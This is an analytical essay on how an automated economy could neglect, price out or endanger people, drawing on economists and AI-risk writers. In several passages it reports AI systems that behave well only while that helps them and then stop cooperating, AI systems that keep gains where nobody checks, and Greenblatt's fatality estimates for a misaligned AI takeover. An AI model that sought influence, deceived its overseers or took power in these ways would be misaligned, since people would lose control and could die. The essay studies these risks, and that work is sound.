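A network of factories and laboratories that makes essential medicines might cost $10 billion a year to run, however many people buy from it. A billion buyers could cover that cost by paying $10 each. If only ten million buyers remain, each must pay $1,000, even though the factories are as efficient as before. If half of them can't afford that, the price for the rest rises to $2,000, which may drive out still more. The network could close while millions of people still needed its medicines. This could happen even if the population didn't shrink, because people who lose their incomes can no longer buy the medicines.

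But automation could also reduce the fixed cost. Much of the $10 billion would pay for engineers, managers and inspectors, and AI could do their work cheaply. The robots in Critch and Russell's story could build a small factory almost anywhere. If automation cut the fixed cost to $100 million, ten million buyers would again pay only $10 each. Households might not need some large networks, since they could use solar panels instead of a distant power station.

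Small automated workshops would not remove every obstacle to supplying people. A pipe or power line costs about as much per kilometre whether it serves ten homes or a thousand, and a workshop may still depend on chips and chemicals from the larger economy. People would also need permission to use the machines. Even so, fixed costs are probably a weaker reason to expect neglect in a highly automated economy than in today's, because the technology that replaces human workers also makes people cheaper to supply. The most dangerous time may be the transition, if large suppliers close before small-scale replacements are ready.

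### How dependence could turn a shock into a collapse

Neglect could remain hidden until a crisis. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. In the "decisive" kind, an extremely powerful AI system causes a sudden disaster. In the "accumulative" kind, many smaller harms weaken society over time, until a shock it could once have absorbed causes a collapse it can't recover from. Kasirzadeh compares this to the build-up of greenhouse gases, where each emission seems minor but the total can change the climate irreversibly.

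Kasirzadeh illustrates the second kind with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and a universal basic income has fallen short because companies resisted the taxes needed to fund it. Fake videos and propaganda have made people distrust what they see and hear. Criminals use household devices to attack infrastructure, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash already unstable financial markets, and riots follow. Distrust hampers efforts to restore order, while errors in AI systems spread through hospitals and communication networks. Governments are too busy with their own crises to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

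None of the earlier problems would have destroyed civilisation alone. They matter because they remove the things that normally help a society recover, such as savings, trust and working institutions. Critch and Russell compare people who depend on AI to ants that feed on acacia trees, lose the ability to digest anything else, and end up having to protect the trees. People who had forgotten how to run a water system by hand would depend on AI in a similar way. Neglect could slow their recovery further. If data centres paid most of the electricity bills, a power company would have a commercial reason to reconnect them before homes.

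The "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which Chin (2025) cites in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, is a small example of slow automation followed by sudden failure. Trading firms had spent years automating their work. Then one very large sell order, followed by selling from high-frequency trading algorithms, helped erase almost $1 trillion from the US stock market. Prices fell and rebounded in less than half an hour. The episode shows that systems can fail much faster than people came to depend on them, although in this case the market recovered and nobody lost access to food or water.

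One objection to Kasirzadeh's account is that earlier civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out or permanently losing its potential. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites the worldwide disruption from COVID-19. This is a reason to think a collapse could become global, but not that it would be permanent. Economies resumed most of their activity within a few years of the pandemic. A collapse that destroyed the automated economy would kill a great many people, but it might also restore people's influence, because there would again be work that only people could do.

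Christiano gives one reason why recovery might fail in the second half of his account. He describes AI systems that seek influence and behave well only while that helps them. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack sets off a series of failures in automated systems, and the influence-seeking systems then stop cooperating. When the crisis ends, people still face powerful machines that they can't remove. This scenario depends on AI systems seeking power, so it is closer to an AI takeover than to neglect.

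### Whether governments or charitable AI systems would step in

Running the imaginary medicine network for its last ten million customers would cost $10 billion a year, less than 0.01% of the world's current annual output of more than $100 trillion. A hundred services of that size would cost less than 1%, and an automated economy might be many times larger than today's. A single government, a rich person, or an AI system with charitable goals could pay for them.

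Christiano expects people to disagree for a long time about whether anything is wrong, because many of them really will be getting richer. Companies that benefit from the arrangement may also resist interference. Clarke gives the example of Facebook, which spent $17 million lobbying the US government in 2019, when regulators were trying to introduce new rules. These obstacles could delay a response to early warnings, such as rising repair costs or the closure of rural clinics. They would do less to delay a response to news that millions of people had no food. A famine would be hard to hide unless AI systems controlled most of what people saw and heard.

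Christiano also thinks states that try to slow the process will quickly fall behind economically and militarily. That may be true of a state that bans automation, but a state could instead keep its automated industries and spend 1% of their output on feeding people. That expense seems too small to decide a contest between countries.

It is less clear whether the state would still want to help, because it would no longer depend on the people it supported. People living on public rations would be protected from neglect by companies, but a change of policy could end their support. Relying on a single charitable AI system would carry a similar risk. The system might also start to pursue a proxy for helping people, such as maximising the number of meals it recorded as delivered. Having several independent providers would reduce both problems, because people could turn to another if one failed.

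Critch and Russell want governments to act before a rescue becomes necessary. They propose that one or more institutions monitor how automated companies interact worldwide and check whether people can still shut down or redirect them. Inspectors who looked at companies one by one could miss the problem, since each company might be following the law while the group stopped serving people. Companies would also report their use of computing power, much as they already report their use of money or controlled substances.

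Monitoring and money would help least in a sudden collapse. A government has years to replace a water company that is slowly withdrawing from unprofitable towns, but in a blackout covering several continents, its communications, fuel deliveries and emergency plans might depend on the systems that had just failed. Local generators, food stores and staff who could run essential services by hand would give people more time, but Christiano warns that reducing society's dependence on fragile machines might be very expensive.

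## How people could be priced out of land, energy and food

People with farmland and a well could survive even if every company stopped serving them, but only while they kept the land and water. They could lose both without theft or violence if operators of machines could earn more from the same land and water, and therefore pay more for them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that this would appear as rising prices for basic resources such as land, energy and raw materials.

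### Hunger in a place that has food

The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) that people can starve even when there is plenty of food, because they have lost the means to get it. In a market economy, people can legitimately get food by growing it, buying it, working for it, or receiving it as a gift, an inheritance or a state benefit. A person's "exchange entitlement" is Sen's term for all the combinations of goods they could get in exchange for what they own, including their ability to work. Without charity, a person starves if none of those combinations includes enough food.

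People can be priced out of food even if their own circumstances haven't changed. If the price of rice triples and a barber charges the same as before, each haircut buys a third as much rice. A sharecropper, who receives part of the harvest, is safer than a labourer on a fixed money wage. Sen points out that even with the same total food supply, some people can go hungry because others have become richer, bought more food and pushed up the price. Machines could also push up the price of food by bidding for farmland.

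Sen's best-known case is the Bengal famine of 1943. By his calculation, the rice supply that year was about 5% below the average of the previous five years, but 13% above that of 1941, when there was no famine. When he included wheat, the food supply per person was still about 9% higher than in 1941. Yet the wholesale price of rice in Calcutta rose about fivefold between December 1941 and August 1943.

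Most of those who starved came from the countryside. In Calcutta, the authorities treated food for industry as a wartime obligation, and special schemes guaranteed supplies to more than a million employees and their dependants. Villagers walked to the city to look for food, and in October 1943 relief organisations disposed of 3,363 bodies there. This fits the idea of implicit alignment well, because the state took most care to feed the people whose work it needed.

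The economic historian Cormac Ó Gráda (2010), in *‘Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency’*, doubts that Bengal had enough food. Even a normal rice harvest provided less than 2,000 kilocalories a day per adult man or equivalent, so a small shortfall was dangerous. Officials who blamed hoarders searched the districts in June 1943 and Calcutta in August, but found almost no surplus. Of 622 prosecutions for hoarding and profiteering in July, only 43 concerned rice. However, *The Bengal Famine and the Nationalist Case for Food* reports that later research has largely supported Sen's position. If Ó Gráda is right, Bengal was not a case of starvation amid plenty. Even so, Sen's account explains why factory workers ate while villagers died, which a general shortage alone would not.

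Sen also attributes the absence of famine in rich countries to social security rather than to high average incomes. He thought that without benefits, unemployment in Britain and America at the time would have caused widespread starvation. If AI ended most paid work, far more people would be unemployed, and national wealth, however large, would not feed them unless they had some claim on it.

### A population race against machines

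In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2018) consider what might happen if people had to bid against machines for resources. They adapt Thomas Malthus's 1798 theory that a population keeps growing until scarce resources hold it at bare subsistence. Their version has two populations: ordinary humans, and AI systems that humans do not or cannot own.

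People and AI systems both work to obtain goods, which they use to survive and multiply. The food and housing people need to reproduce are largely fixed by biology, while making more AI systems from energy, silicon and aluminium keeps getting cheaper. Korinek and Stiglitz cite the rule of thumb that computing power per dollar doubles about every two years. The AI systems also become more productive than people, so they earn more while needing less to reproduce.

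At first, trade with AI systems looks good for people. The systems mostly need things such as silicon, which people have little direct use for, and they supply cheap goods in return. But as they multiply, they begin to compete with people for land and energy. Suppose a hectare earns $1,000 a year after costs when it grows food, and $10,000 when it holds solar panels that power AI. An AI operator can offer nearly $10,000 in rent, and a farmer has to match the offer or leave. Farming continues only if food prices rise enough to make it equally profitable, and people who can't pay those prices go without. Korinek and Stiglitz expect real incomes to fall until the human population shrinks, though they think it could shrink through lower birth rates rather than starvation.

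Wages could rise for years before people are priced out, so even a decade of rising pay would be weak evidence that they were safe. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model, inspired by simulations from Korinek and Suh (2024), in which AI takes over every task within a fixed time. Wages grow at first because better machines make the remaining human work more valuable. They then collapse before automation is complete, when too many people are competing for too few remaining tasks.

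A worldwide shortage of land looks distant, though local shortages of water or grid capacity could arrive much earlier. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay on wealth after full automation, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimate that roughly 5% of world income goes to owners of natural resources, with few signs of an increase. They presume this share would approach 100% if solar panels and robot factories eventually filled the world, but think it may stay low for a long time. Pasture in Montana costs about $920 an acre, so the price of a median American house would buy more than 400 acres. Energy use is also far from its physical limit, since by Korinek and Stiglitz's figure humanity uses only about 0.1% as much energy as the Earth receives from the sun.

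### What comparative advantage guarantees

Economists' standard answer to the fear that machines will leave people with nothing to sell is comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything.

Suppose that in an hour a machine can check 1,000 documents or pack 100 boxes, while a person can check one document or pack ten boxes. Packing a box takes the machine as long as checking ten documents, but takes the person only as long as checking a tenth of a document. The person should therefore pack while the machine checks. An hour of the person's packing saves the machine six minutes, enough to check 100 documents. Any payment for that hour worth more than one document and less than 100 leaves both sides better off.

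If a machine can do a person's hour of work in six minutes, nobody will pay the person more for that hour than six minutes of machine time costs. If the machine rents for $100 an hour, the person can earn up to $10 an hour. If it rents for 50 cents, the limit is five cents, or 50 cents for ten hours' work. A worker whose food costs $2 a day would then starve despite gaining from every trade. Korinek and Stiglitz note that firms might not even hire at such wages, because workers who earn less than the cost of living can become unable to stay productive.

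Wages therefore depend partly on how scarce machine time is. While shortages of chips or power stations keep it expensive, people can still earn good wages for work that frees machines for other tasks. Those wages fall as the supply of chips and power catches up with demand.

The principle of comparative advantage also assumes that people have the same resources whether or not they trade. A farmer who owns her field can turn down a job packing boxes for five cents an hour and eat what she grows, but a neighbour who rents her field can do so only until the landlord gets a better offer. Comparative advantage does not protect the neighbour from losing the field, which matters far more to her survival than what she is paid to pack boxes.

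### Falling behind in land and in wealth

Two simple calculations with illustrative growth rates show how losing the means to live differs from losing a share of the world's wealth.

In the land calculation, people rent the land that feeds them. Their incomes grow by 3% a year and rents grow by 10%, so after *t* years they can afford (1.03/1.10)<sup>*t*</sup> times as much land as at the start. That amount halves in about 10.5 years and falls to 1% of its starting level in about 70. A household that initially spent 5% of its income on this land would need its entire income to rent the same land after about 46 years. Crop yields would have to rise by about 6.8% a year to cancel the effect.

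In the wealth calculation, people live on investments and consume 2% of their wealth a year. AI-run owners earn the same return, *r*, but reinvest everything. Human wealth therefore grows at *r* minus 2% a year and AI-held wealth at *r*, so the ratio of human to AI-held wealth after *t* years is *e*<sup>−0.02*t*</sup> times its starting value. After a century, the ratio is about 13.5% of its starting value. Human wealth still grows whenever the return exceeds 2%, as this table shows for a return of 5%.

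| Years | Land that renters can afford | Human wealth | AI-held wealth | Ratio of human to AI-held wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 10 | 52% | 1.3 | 1.6 | 82% |
| 50 | 3.7% | 4.5 | 12 | 37% |
| 100 | 0.14% | 20 | 148 | 13.5% |

Only the land case threatens survival directly. In the wealth case, people end the century about 20 times richer, and if they began with 90% of all wealth, they would still hold about 55% of it. This is relative disempowerment, and it could continue for a very long time without anyone going hungry.

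But as people's share of wealth shrinks, they can end up able to afford less of anything in fixed supply. Suppose land rents rise at 5% a year, in step with AI-held wealth, while people's spending rises at 3%. The amount of land they can afford to rent then halves in about 36 years, even though they can buy more and more mass-produced goods. People who own their land escape this because they don't pay rent. Those who own shares but no land are partly exposed, and those who own neither are in the most danger.

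The wealth calculation depends on the gap in saving rates. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes an argument that wealth shares would stay roughly fixed after full automation, because everyone would have equally good AI advisers and earn the same return. That holds only if everyone also saves at the same rate. Few fortunes have compounded for centuries. Christiano's *Machine intelligence and capital* attributes this largely to people being the world's most important resource and no generation being able to control the next. An AI system that kept the same goal for centuries would not have the problem of heirs spending what their parents saved, and neither would a human family trust with strict enough rules.

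### Who would own the machines

Davidson's main economic objection, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, is that there may be no AI-run owners for people to fall behind. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If they do earn wages, competition may push their pay down to the cost of running them, because AI workers can be copied. If they earn more than that, governments can tax their income at over 50% and give the money to people. Davidson also doesn't see why competition would lead AI systems to own property, since a person can let an AI make as much money as possible without supervision and still own the proceeds.

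This is a good reason to expect humanity as a whole to stay rich, but most people own very little capital. Trammell and Patel report that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. The richest 1% of households hold 54% of publicly traded shares, while the poorest half hold 1%. About half of the wealth of that poorest half is real estate, mostly homes, and an ordinary house contributes nothing to making robots or computers. Davidson accepts that wealth would become very concentrated. Someone without capital would be no better off if the bidder who outbid them were a human billionaire with a data centre rather than an independent AI.

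People in poor countries may be even worse off. Trammell and Patel explain that these countries have been catching up by importing equipment that makes their plentiful labour more productive. If machines replace labour, poor countries can no longer catch up this way, and each country's income depends on the capital it already has. Natural resources would not make up the difference, partly because foreigners own so much of them, including about half of South Africa's.

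Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, doubts that even today's owners of capital would keep their position. The landed aristocracy held most of the capital and controlled the political system when the Industrial Revolution began, but within one or two centuries it was a minor force. New wealth came from factories and railways rather than farmland. Many new firms started small and grew by reinvesting their own profits, so outsiders had little chance to buy a stake. Beren expects AI to also create unfamiliar kinds of capital, and the AI systems that run new businesses to understand them much better than human investors do.

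In Beren's account, the AI systems would use this advantage to keep some of the gains, and the owners' small losses would compound. If 1% of the original owners' share went to newcomers in each round of investment, the owners would have about 37% of their initial share after 100 rounds and 5% after 300. Beren thinks existing owners in today's economy probably capture less than half of new value, so the decline could be much faster. Formal ownership might also give them little power by then, since shareholders already struggle to control the managers of their companies.

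The historical comparison is weak in one respect, though, because industrialists could own factories in their own names, while an AI system can keep its gains only if the law allows it or nobody checks where the money went. Beren concedes that there is little direct economic incentive to build AI agents that work for themselves. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* adds that the aristocracy never had a single interest. That may make Beren's scenario more likely, because individual owners could profit from giving AI more freedom even as the human share shrank.

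Beren thinks people would probably live much better than they do now during a transition lasting decades or centuries. Their survival after that would depend on how fiercely AI systems competed and how much the systems' needs overlapped with ours. AI systems might find it easier to expand into space than to outbid people for resources on Earth. His argument therefore supports the wealth calculation much more than the land calculation.

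### Taxing capital and land

If a few people or machines owned nearly everything, governments could still tax them and support everyone else. Trammell and Patel think full automation would make this easier in one respect, because governments would no longer need to limit taxes to encourage people to work hard. Keeping people alive would also take only a small part of a very rich economy's output.

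Capital is difficult to tax because it can leave. Suppose an investor has equal holdings in two countries, one country raises its tax, and the investor puts all new investment in the other. Trammell and Patel calculate that with a 5% return, the low-tax country would have twice as much of the capital in about a decade. With a 100% return, it would take a year. Robot factories would not need local workers, so they could go almost anywhere, perhaps even into international waters or space. Trammell and Patel therefore think countries would need to coordinate their taxes. They expect this to be hard, because a tax haven that attracted enough capital could outgrow the countries trying to punish it. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) responds that their forecast combines many separate questions, including how quickly equipment wears out and who actually bears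 the cost of a tax.

Owners can't move land abroad to avoid a tax, but Trammell and Patel object that a land tax could not raise more than landowners earn from their land, which is about 5% of income at present. That is too little to stop inequality from growing. Worldwide, a tax at that limit would raise about $5 trillion a year, or roughly $600 per person.

For survival, however, a land tax has an advantage over a larger tax on profits, because the payments it funds would rise with rents. If a government collected all the rent on a country's land and divided it equally among a million citizens, each would receive enough to rent a millionth of the land, however high machines bid up the rents. Korinek and Stiglitz propose something similar, an income that governments adjust regularly to keep pace with the prices of scarce resources. Such a payment would remove the danger in the land calculation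 for as long as a government was willing and able to make it.

In *Dos Capital*, his reply to Trammell and Patel, Mowshowitz challenges their more basic assumption that the world will go on supporting humanity. A tax system depends on officials, courts and police, and if they no longer answered to people, a well-designed tax would not help. Davidson's confidence that humans could tax AI income depends on the same institutions, so his economic objection holds only if he is right that some humans would keep control of the state.

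### People trading with one another

People the machine economy didn't need could still work for each other. Farmers would need houses, builders would need medical care, and nurses would need food. Some buyers would also prefer a human supplier even if a machine could do the job. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, a follow-up by Trammell, considers whether such "human-intrinsic" goods could sustain workers' share of income. Live sport and artistic performance are obvious candidates.

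Jobs such as singing and nursing would move money between people, but they wouldn't produce food. A singer and a nurse can pay each other indefinitely, but both will go hungry unless someone they trade with has land. Singers could live very well if rich humans owned much of the economy and liked hearing people sing, but if machines had bought most of the land and did not value singing, few of the singers' customers would have food to trade.

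A separate human economy would need its own land, water and energy. With enough of these it could work, since people fed themselves for thousands of years without machines, although in much smaller numbers. Keeping these resources would be harder. Each member would gain by buying cheap machine-made goods, such as tractors or medicine, but would have to pay with something the machines' operators wanted. If human labour was nearly worthless to the operators, that would often be land. Purchases that made sense for each buyer could then shrink the territory that everyone else in the human economy relied on.

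To keep people from being priced out, Korinek and Stiglitz suggest a law barring them from transferring the share of scarce resources they start out owning. People could then go on using those resources no matter how much machines offered for them. Korinek and Stiglitz call the result a human "reservation". People use energy up, so they would instead need a permanent right to a certain flow of it.

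### When property rights hold

In an economy where machines can outbid people, the best protection is the right of people who own farmland to refuse to sell it. As long as courts enforce that right, higher bids can't starve anyone living on the land. But it doesn't protect people who own no land, and the same courts would enforce the eviction of tenants who couldn't pay higher rents.

Many owners would also choose to sell. Korinek and Stiglitz expect this because people may be less patient than AI systems, and because an AI system that earns more from a field can pay more for it. A farmer who sold her land for 50 years' income might be making a reasonable choice for herself, but her grandchildren could never buy it back. Trammell and Patel raise a similar worry about savings. They suggest that governments might have to cap how fast people can spend their wealth, so that families don't use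 up assets their descendants will always depend on.

Other owners would be forced to sell. Ó Gráda describes a huge increase in land transfers during the Bengal famine, when hundreds of thousands of peasant farmers had to give up some or all of their land. Such sales require no change in property law. A tax based on the market value of land could also force owners to sell, though more slowly, if machines drove up the value of a farm while its income from crops stayed the same.

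A ban on sales would stop most of this, but it would keep some people poorer than they could be, and owners who wanted to sell would have a reason to oppose it. The ban would also have to stay in force for generations, and lawmakers could repeal it at any time.

### The votes on data centres

American voters have already had to decide how much land, water and power to give to data centres. In November 2026, Political Wire reported that they had voted against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure. Opponents worried about utility bills, water use and air pollution.

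The companies that want these buildings can pay far more for electricity than a household can, but money doesn't give them extra votes. A successful measure works a little like Korinek and Stiglitz's reservation, because it takes some land or water off the market however much the highest bidder would pay. The results are also evidence against the idea that people would fail to notice, since these voters objected to higher bills long before anyone's food was at risk.

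Nobody yet knows how much construction the measures will prevent and how much they will only move elsewhere. A company that loses a vote in one town can try another, and it would have even more places to choose from if its data centres needed no local staff. The votes also worked because human officials still run local government and carry out the results. A town can protect its own water, but most of its food comes from farmland in places where its residents have no vote.

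## How industrial growth or war could make Earth uninhabitable

A farmer can keep her land by refusing every offer for it, but industrial growth could still harm her by heating the climate or poisoning her river. The damage could also reach islands and remote valleys where people might otherwise survive neglect and rising prices. The deaths would be a side effect of industrial expansion, so nobody would have to intend them.

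In Critch and Tsimerman's story about solar panels replacing farms, pollution also makes some regions toxic to humans, which makes no difference to the machines. Fine soot and heavy metals damage lungs and nerves but not motors, and a factory without human staff can keep running when the air is bad. Operators would still control pollutants that harm machines, such as corrosive gases and dust that settles on solar panels. Much pollution is worst near its source, and people with the right equipment can filter air and water, so pollution would probably kill people in some regions rather than everywhere. Heat is harder to escape because the atmosphere and oceans carry it around the world.

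### How fast automated industry could grow

Industry would have to grow enormously before its heat mattered. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how quickly that could happen, using US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another. Today a new factory is of little use without workers, so Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most investment replaces worn-out equipment. If robots did all the work, factories could build more robots and more factories. Binder calculates that output could then double about once a year, even with the production methods of 2017. Doubling would take about 20 months if people consumed half the output, and closer to two years if the economy reinvested nearly everything but did without fossil fuels.

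Growth would be slower at first, because almost none of the robots exist yet. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double and two more to double again.

Forethought's *The industrial explosion*, which Davidson co-wrote, also estimates a first doubling time of about a year. It suggests that robots might eventually double in days or weeks, since fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. This is a guess about what is physically possible, not a forecast based on existing machines. Forethought also thinks world energy use could grow 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold.

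Physical limits would not stop this growth in time to protect people. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) concludes that fundamental limits, such as the speed of light and the minimum energy needed for computing, are very unlikely to block explosive growth this century. Conditions would become unsurvivable for people long before production reached those limits.

### Waste heat from 60 times today's energy use

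Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat, though the amount is currently tiny compared with sunlight. Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10<sup>17</sup> watts from the sun, according to Naudé's *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered* (2026). Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, put world energy demand at 633 exajoules a year, which is about 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> watts, or 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface.

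Suppose industry released extra heat equal to 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs. That would be 1.2 × 10<sup>15</sup> watts, about 60 times present energy use. Spread over Earth's surface of 5.1 × 10<sup>14</sup> square metres, it comes to about 2.4 watts per square metre. Doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide adds a little under 4 watts per square metre and is usually expected to cause about 3 °C of warming, so 2.4 watts per square metre would warm the planet by roughly 2 °C.

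| Extra heat, as a share of absorbed sunlight | Multiple of present energy use | Rough eventual warming | Years to reach it at 3% growth | Years to reach it at 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60 | 2 °C | 140 | 16 |
| 3% | 180 | 6 °C | 176 | 20 |
| 6% | 360 | 12 °C | 199 | 22 |

Growth of 30% a year means doubling about every 2.6 years, which is slower than Binder's estimates for a fully automated economy. At that rate, warming would rise from 2 °C to 6 °C in only four years, so a society that waited for clear signs of harm would have little time to react.

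The energy figures are fairly reliable, but the warming estimates are less certain. Naudé uses a simple formula in which the planet's temperature depends only on how much heat it has to radiate away. This gives only about 0.7 °C of warming for the 1% case, which is probably too low because the formula leaves out feedbacks. For example, warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. The table assumes that warming stays proportional to heat, which becomes doubtful at 12 °C. Oceans also take decades or longer to warm fully, so temperatures would lag behind the dates in the table.

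Some authors continue the calculation until the oceans boil. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that this would take 67 years if energy use grew 15% a year. They take that rate from the recent growth of AI's electricity use, which by their figures was only 1.5% of the world total in 2024, and apply it to all energy use. If only AI's electricity use grew that fast, it would take about 70 years just to reach the 1% level. Naudé gets 26 years by assuming that superintelligent AI raises economic growth to 35% a year, but the calculation leaves out Naudé's own assumption that energy use grows 0.9 times as fast as the economy. Including it gives about 30 years. As Naudé notes, people would die long before the oceans boiled, so boiling is the wrong threshold for human survival.

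### How much heat people can survive

The usual measure of deadly heat is wet-bulb temperature, the lowest temperature air can reach when water evaporates into it. Above about 35 °C, sweating can no longer cool the body, and even a healthy person resting in the shade will die after several hours. Many people die well below this limit. *The existential risk space of climate change* notes deaths at wet-bulb temperatures under 28 °C in the 2003 European heat wave. *Who Pays the Heat Debt?* gives a lower limit for moderate outdoor work, perhaps 30–31 °C.

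Early modelling suggested that some places would pass a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C every year only after the world had warmed by 5–7 °C. *Observational and model evidence together support wide-spread exposure to noncompensable heat* reports that, in later models, parts of South Asia and the Persian Gulf reach this threshold after 3–4 °C of warming. *Humid heat waves at different warming levels* found that this would happen regularly in many densely populated regions at about 4 °C.

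The planet has already warmed by more than 1 °C since the nineteenth century, so another 2 °C from waste heat would take the total past 3 °C. Some regions might become deadly in summer for anyone without air conditioning, and farm work would become dangerous across a much larger area. That could kill a great many people, but it would fall far short of extinction because billions live in cooler places. Even 12 °C of warming might leave parts of Siberia and Antarctica cool enough to live in. Waste heat could cause extinction only if industry kept growing well beyond the 60-fold level and nobody provided shelter and food for the survivors.

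### Heat from sunlight and from fuel

The calculation applies to coal, oil, gas, uranium and nuclear fusion, which all release energy that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel. Solar power adds less heat, because the ground would have absorbed most of the sunlight anyway.

Suppose 100 units of sunlight fall on a field, which reflects 20 and absorbs 80. A solar panel there might reflect 10, turn 20 into electricity and turn 70 into heat. The electricity also becomes heat when used, so the total is 90 units, 10 more than the field alone absorbed. A coal or nuclear plant that produced the same 20 units of electricity would release about 60 units of new heat. On bright desert sand that reflects 40 units, the panel would add 30 units of heat instead of 10. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) calls solar power thermodynamically safe, which is roughly right for dark ground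 but overstates its safety in deserts.

Solar power also needs a lot of land. If panels produce an average of 40 watts per square metre over the day and night, generating 1.2 × 10<sup>15</sup> watts would take about 30 million square kilometres, roughly the area of Africa. Deserts and oceans could hold much of that. But when Nachtrieb and Smith simulated continued growth in energy demand, panels covered the Earth's surface by about 2100. An economy that avoided waste heat by using sunlight could still take the land that people need for food.

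If industry ran on fossil fuels, carbon dioxide would become dangerous before waste heat did. If coal supplied all the world's energy and energy use grew by 30% a year, waste heat would reach 1% of absorbed sunlight in 16 years. By then, people and machines would have burned about 144,000 exajoules' worth of coal, releasing about 3.6 trillion tonnes of carbon at about 25 million tonnes per exajoule. Naudé cites an estimate that 5 trillion tonnes would warm the planet by 4–10 °C. The air would still be breathable, because burning that much carbon would use up only about 1% of the atmosphere's oxygen.

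### Greenblatt's estimates of deaths from industrial expansion

In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates how many people would die if misaligned AI systems had already seized effectively all power. He describes the notes as low-effort and very speculative. He thinks everyone would die if the AI systems had no reason at all to keep people alive, probably because the systems boiled the oceans through industrial activity, dismantled the biosphere for materials or killed people who were slightly in the way.

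But Greenblatt thinks sparing people would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and require the AI systems to give up less than a billionth of the resources they would eventually control, so even a slight wish to keep people alive could be enough. He puts the chance that industrial expansion kills a large fraction of humanity at about 25%, which includes a 15% chance of extinction. On average, he expects it to kill about 30% of people. When he includes other causes, such as killings during the takeover itself, his estimates rise to about 50% of people dead and a 25% chance of extinction within 300 years.

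Greenblatt points out that AI systems with only a slight concern for people might destroy the biosphere and keep the survivors alive in shelters. Preserving the planet would take more resources than sheltering people, though he thinks still less than a billionth of those available.

These percentages don't apply to gradual disempowerment, because they assume that AI systems have defied their developers and taken over. If nobody has seized power, many AI systems may still be trying to serve people, and people may still own property and hold office. Both would make deaths less likely than in Greenblatt's scenario. The physical part of his argument still applies, since factories produce the same heat whoever controls them.

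Greenblatt's argument that restraint sacrifices little is harder to apply to gradual disempowerment. A single ruler who delays expansion for a month loses very little, because nobody else can get ahead, but a company or state with rivals can fall behind permanently. If industry doubles every year, a competitor that pauses alone for a month becomes about 6% smaller than its rivals. If industry doubles every week, it becomes about one-nineteenth their size. Greenblatt lists an industrial race among AI systems that can't coordinate as one case where slight concern for people would fail to save them. Such a race is an exception in his scenario, but in gradual disempowerment, competition is usually why people lose influence.

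Even so, competitors could agree to pause together, and most ways of protecting people don't require a pause. A state could reserve farmland or use cleaner fuel while its industry kept growing. Davidson's question about how strongly incentives favour the harmful activity also applies here. Incentives would strongly favour fast growth, but they would favour making the planet uninhabitable only if cleaner growth were much slower or more expensive.

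### War between automated states

War could give states a reason to grow as fast as possible, even if this damaged the environment. Binder notes that military power depends on industrial capacity, and that if output doubled every year, a state with a two-year head start would produce four times as much as its rival. A government that feared attack might burn coal and build on farmland because a cleaner economy would leave it with fewer weapons.

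Critch and Tsimerman describe how such a war might begin. Automated mining, farming and manufacturing make countries more self-sufficient, so they trade less and have less to lose from fighting. Fleets of tens of millions of drones guard their borders. To look tough in negotiations, leaders program the fleets to attack whenever a rival crosses certain lines. One small violation triggers an automatic response, which crosses another line and triggers a larger one. Leaders find the fighting hard to stop, and trying makes them look weak. The machines keep fighting as people die, and the war eventually kills almost everyone.

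Earlier wars needed soldiers and workers, so a country that lost too many people could not keep fighting. Automated forces would remove that limit. Radioactive fallout and engineered diseases also do far more harm to people than to machines, so a state with an automated army and automated factories could use them with less fear of retaliation in kind. In another of Critch and Tsimerman's stories, a robotics company fighting governments releases pathogens after vaccinating its own staff, and most people die.

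But if people contributed nothing to the war effort, an enemy would have less reason to kill them. It would aim at power stations, chip factories and drone bases, which could be far from cities. Most civilians might die from losing electricity, water and food rather than from the weapons themselves. Some of the worst side effects would hurt machines too. For example, smoke from burning cities after a nuclear war could block sunlight, ruining harvests and reducing the output of solar panels.

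The least convincing part of this scenario is leaders giving up the ability to call off their own drones, since they and their families would be among the likely victims and would have a strong reason to keep a working override. They might still lose it if waiting for human approval made a fleet too slow to defend itself. Killing everyone would also be harder than killing almost everyone, because forces fighting over factories and borders would have little reason to reach isolated communities. Extinction would probably require lasting damage to the climate, or a disease that spread everywhere.

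### Whether industry would move to space

Industry might move into space before it made Earth uninhabitable. Sunlight is stronger in orbit and can be continuous, so a square metre of solar panel there can produce about seven times as much electricity as one on the ground. Companies are already planning for this. Nachtrieb and Smith, one of whom works for the rocket company Blue Origin, report that SpaceX applied in early 2026 for permission to launch a constellation of AI data centres into orbit.

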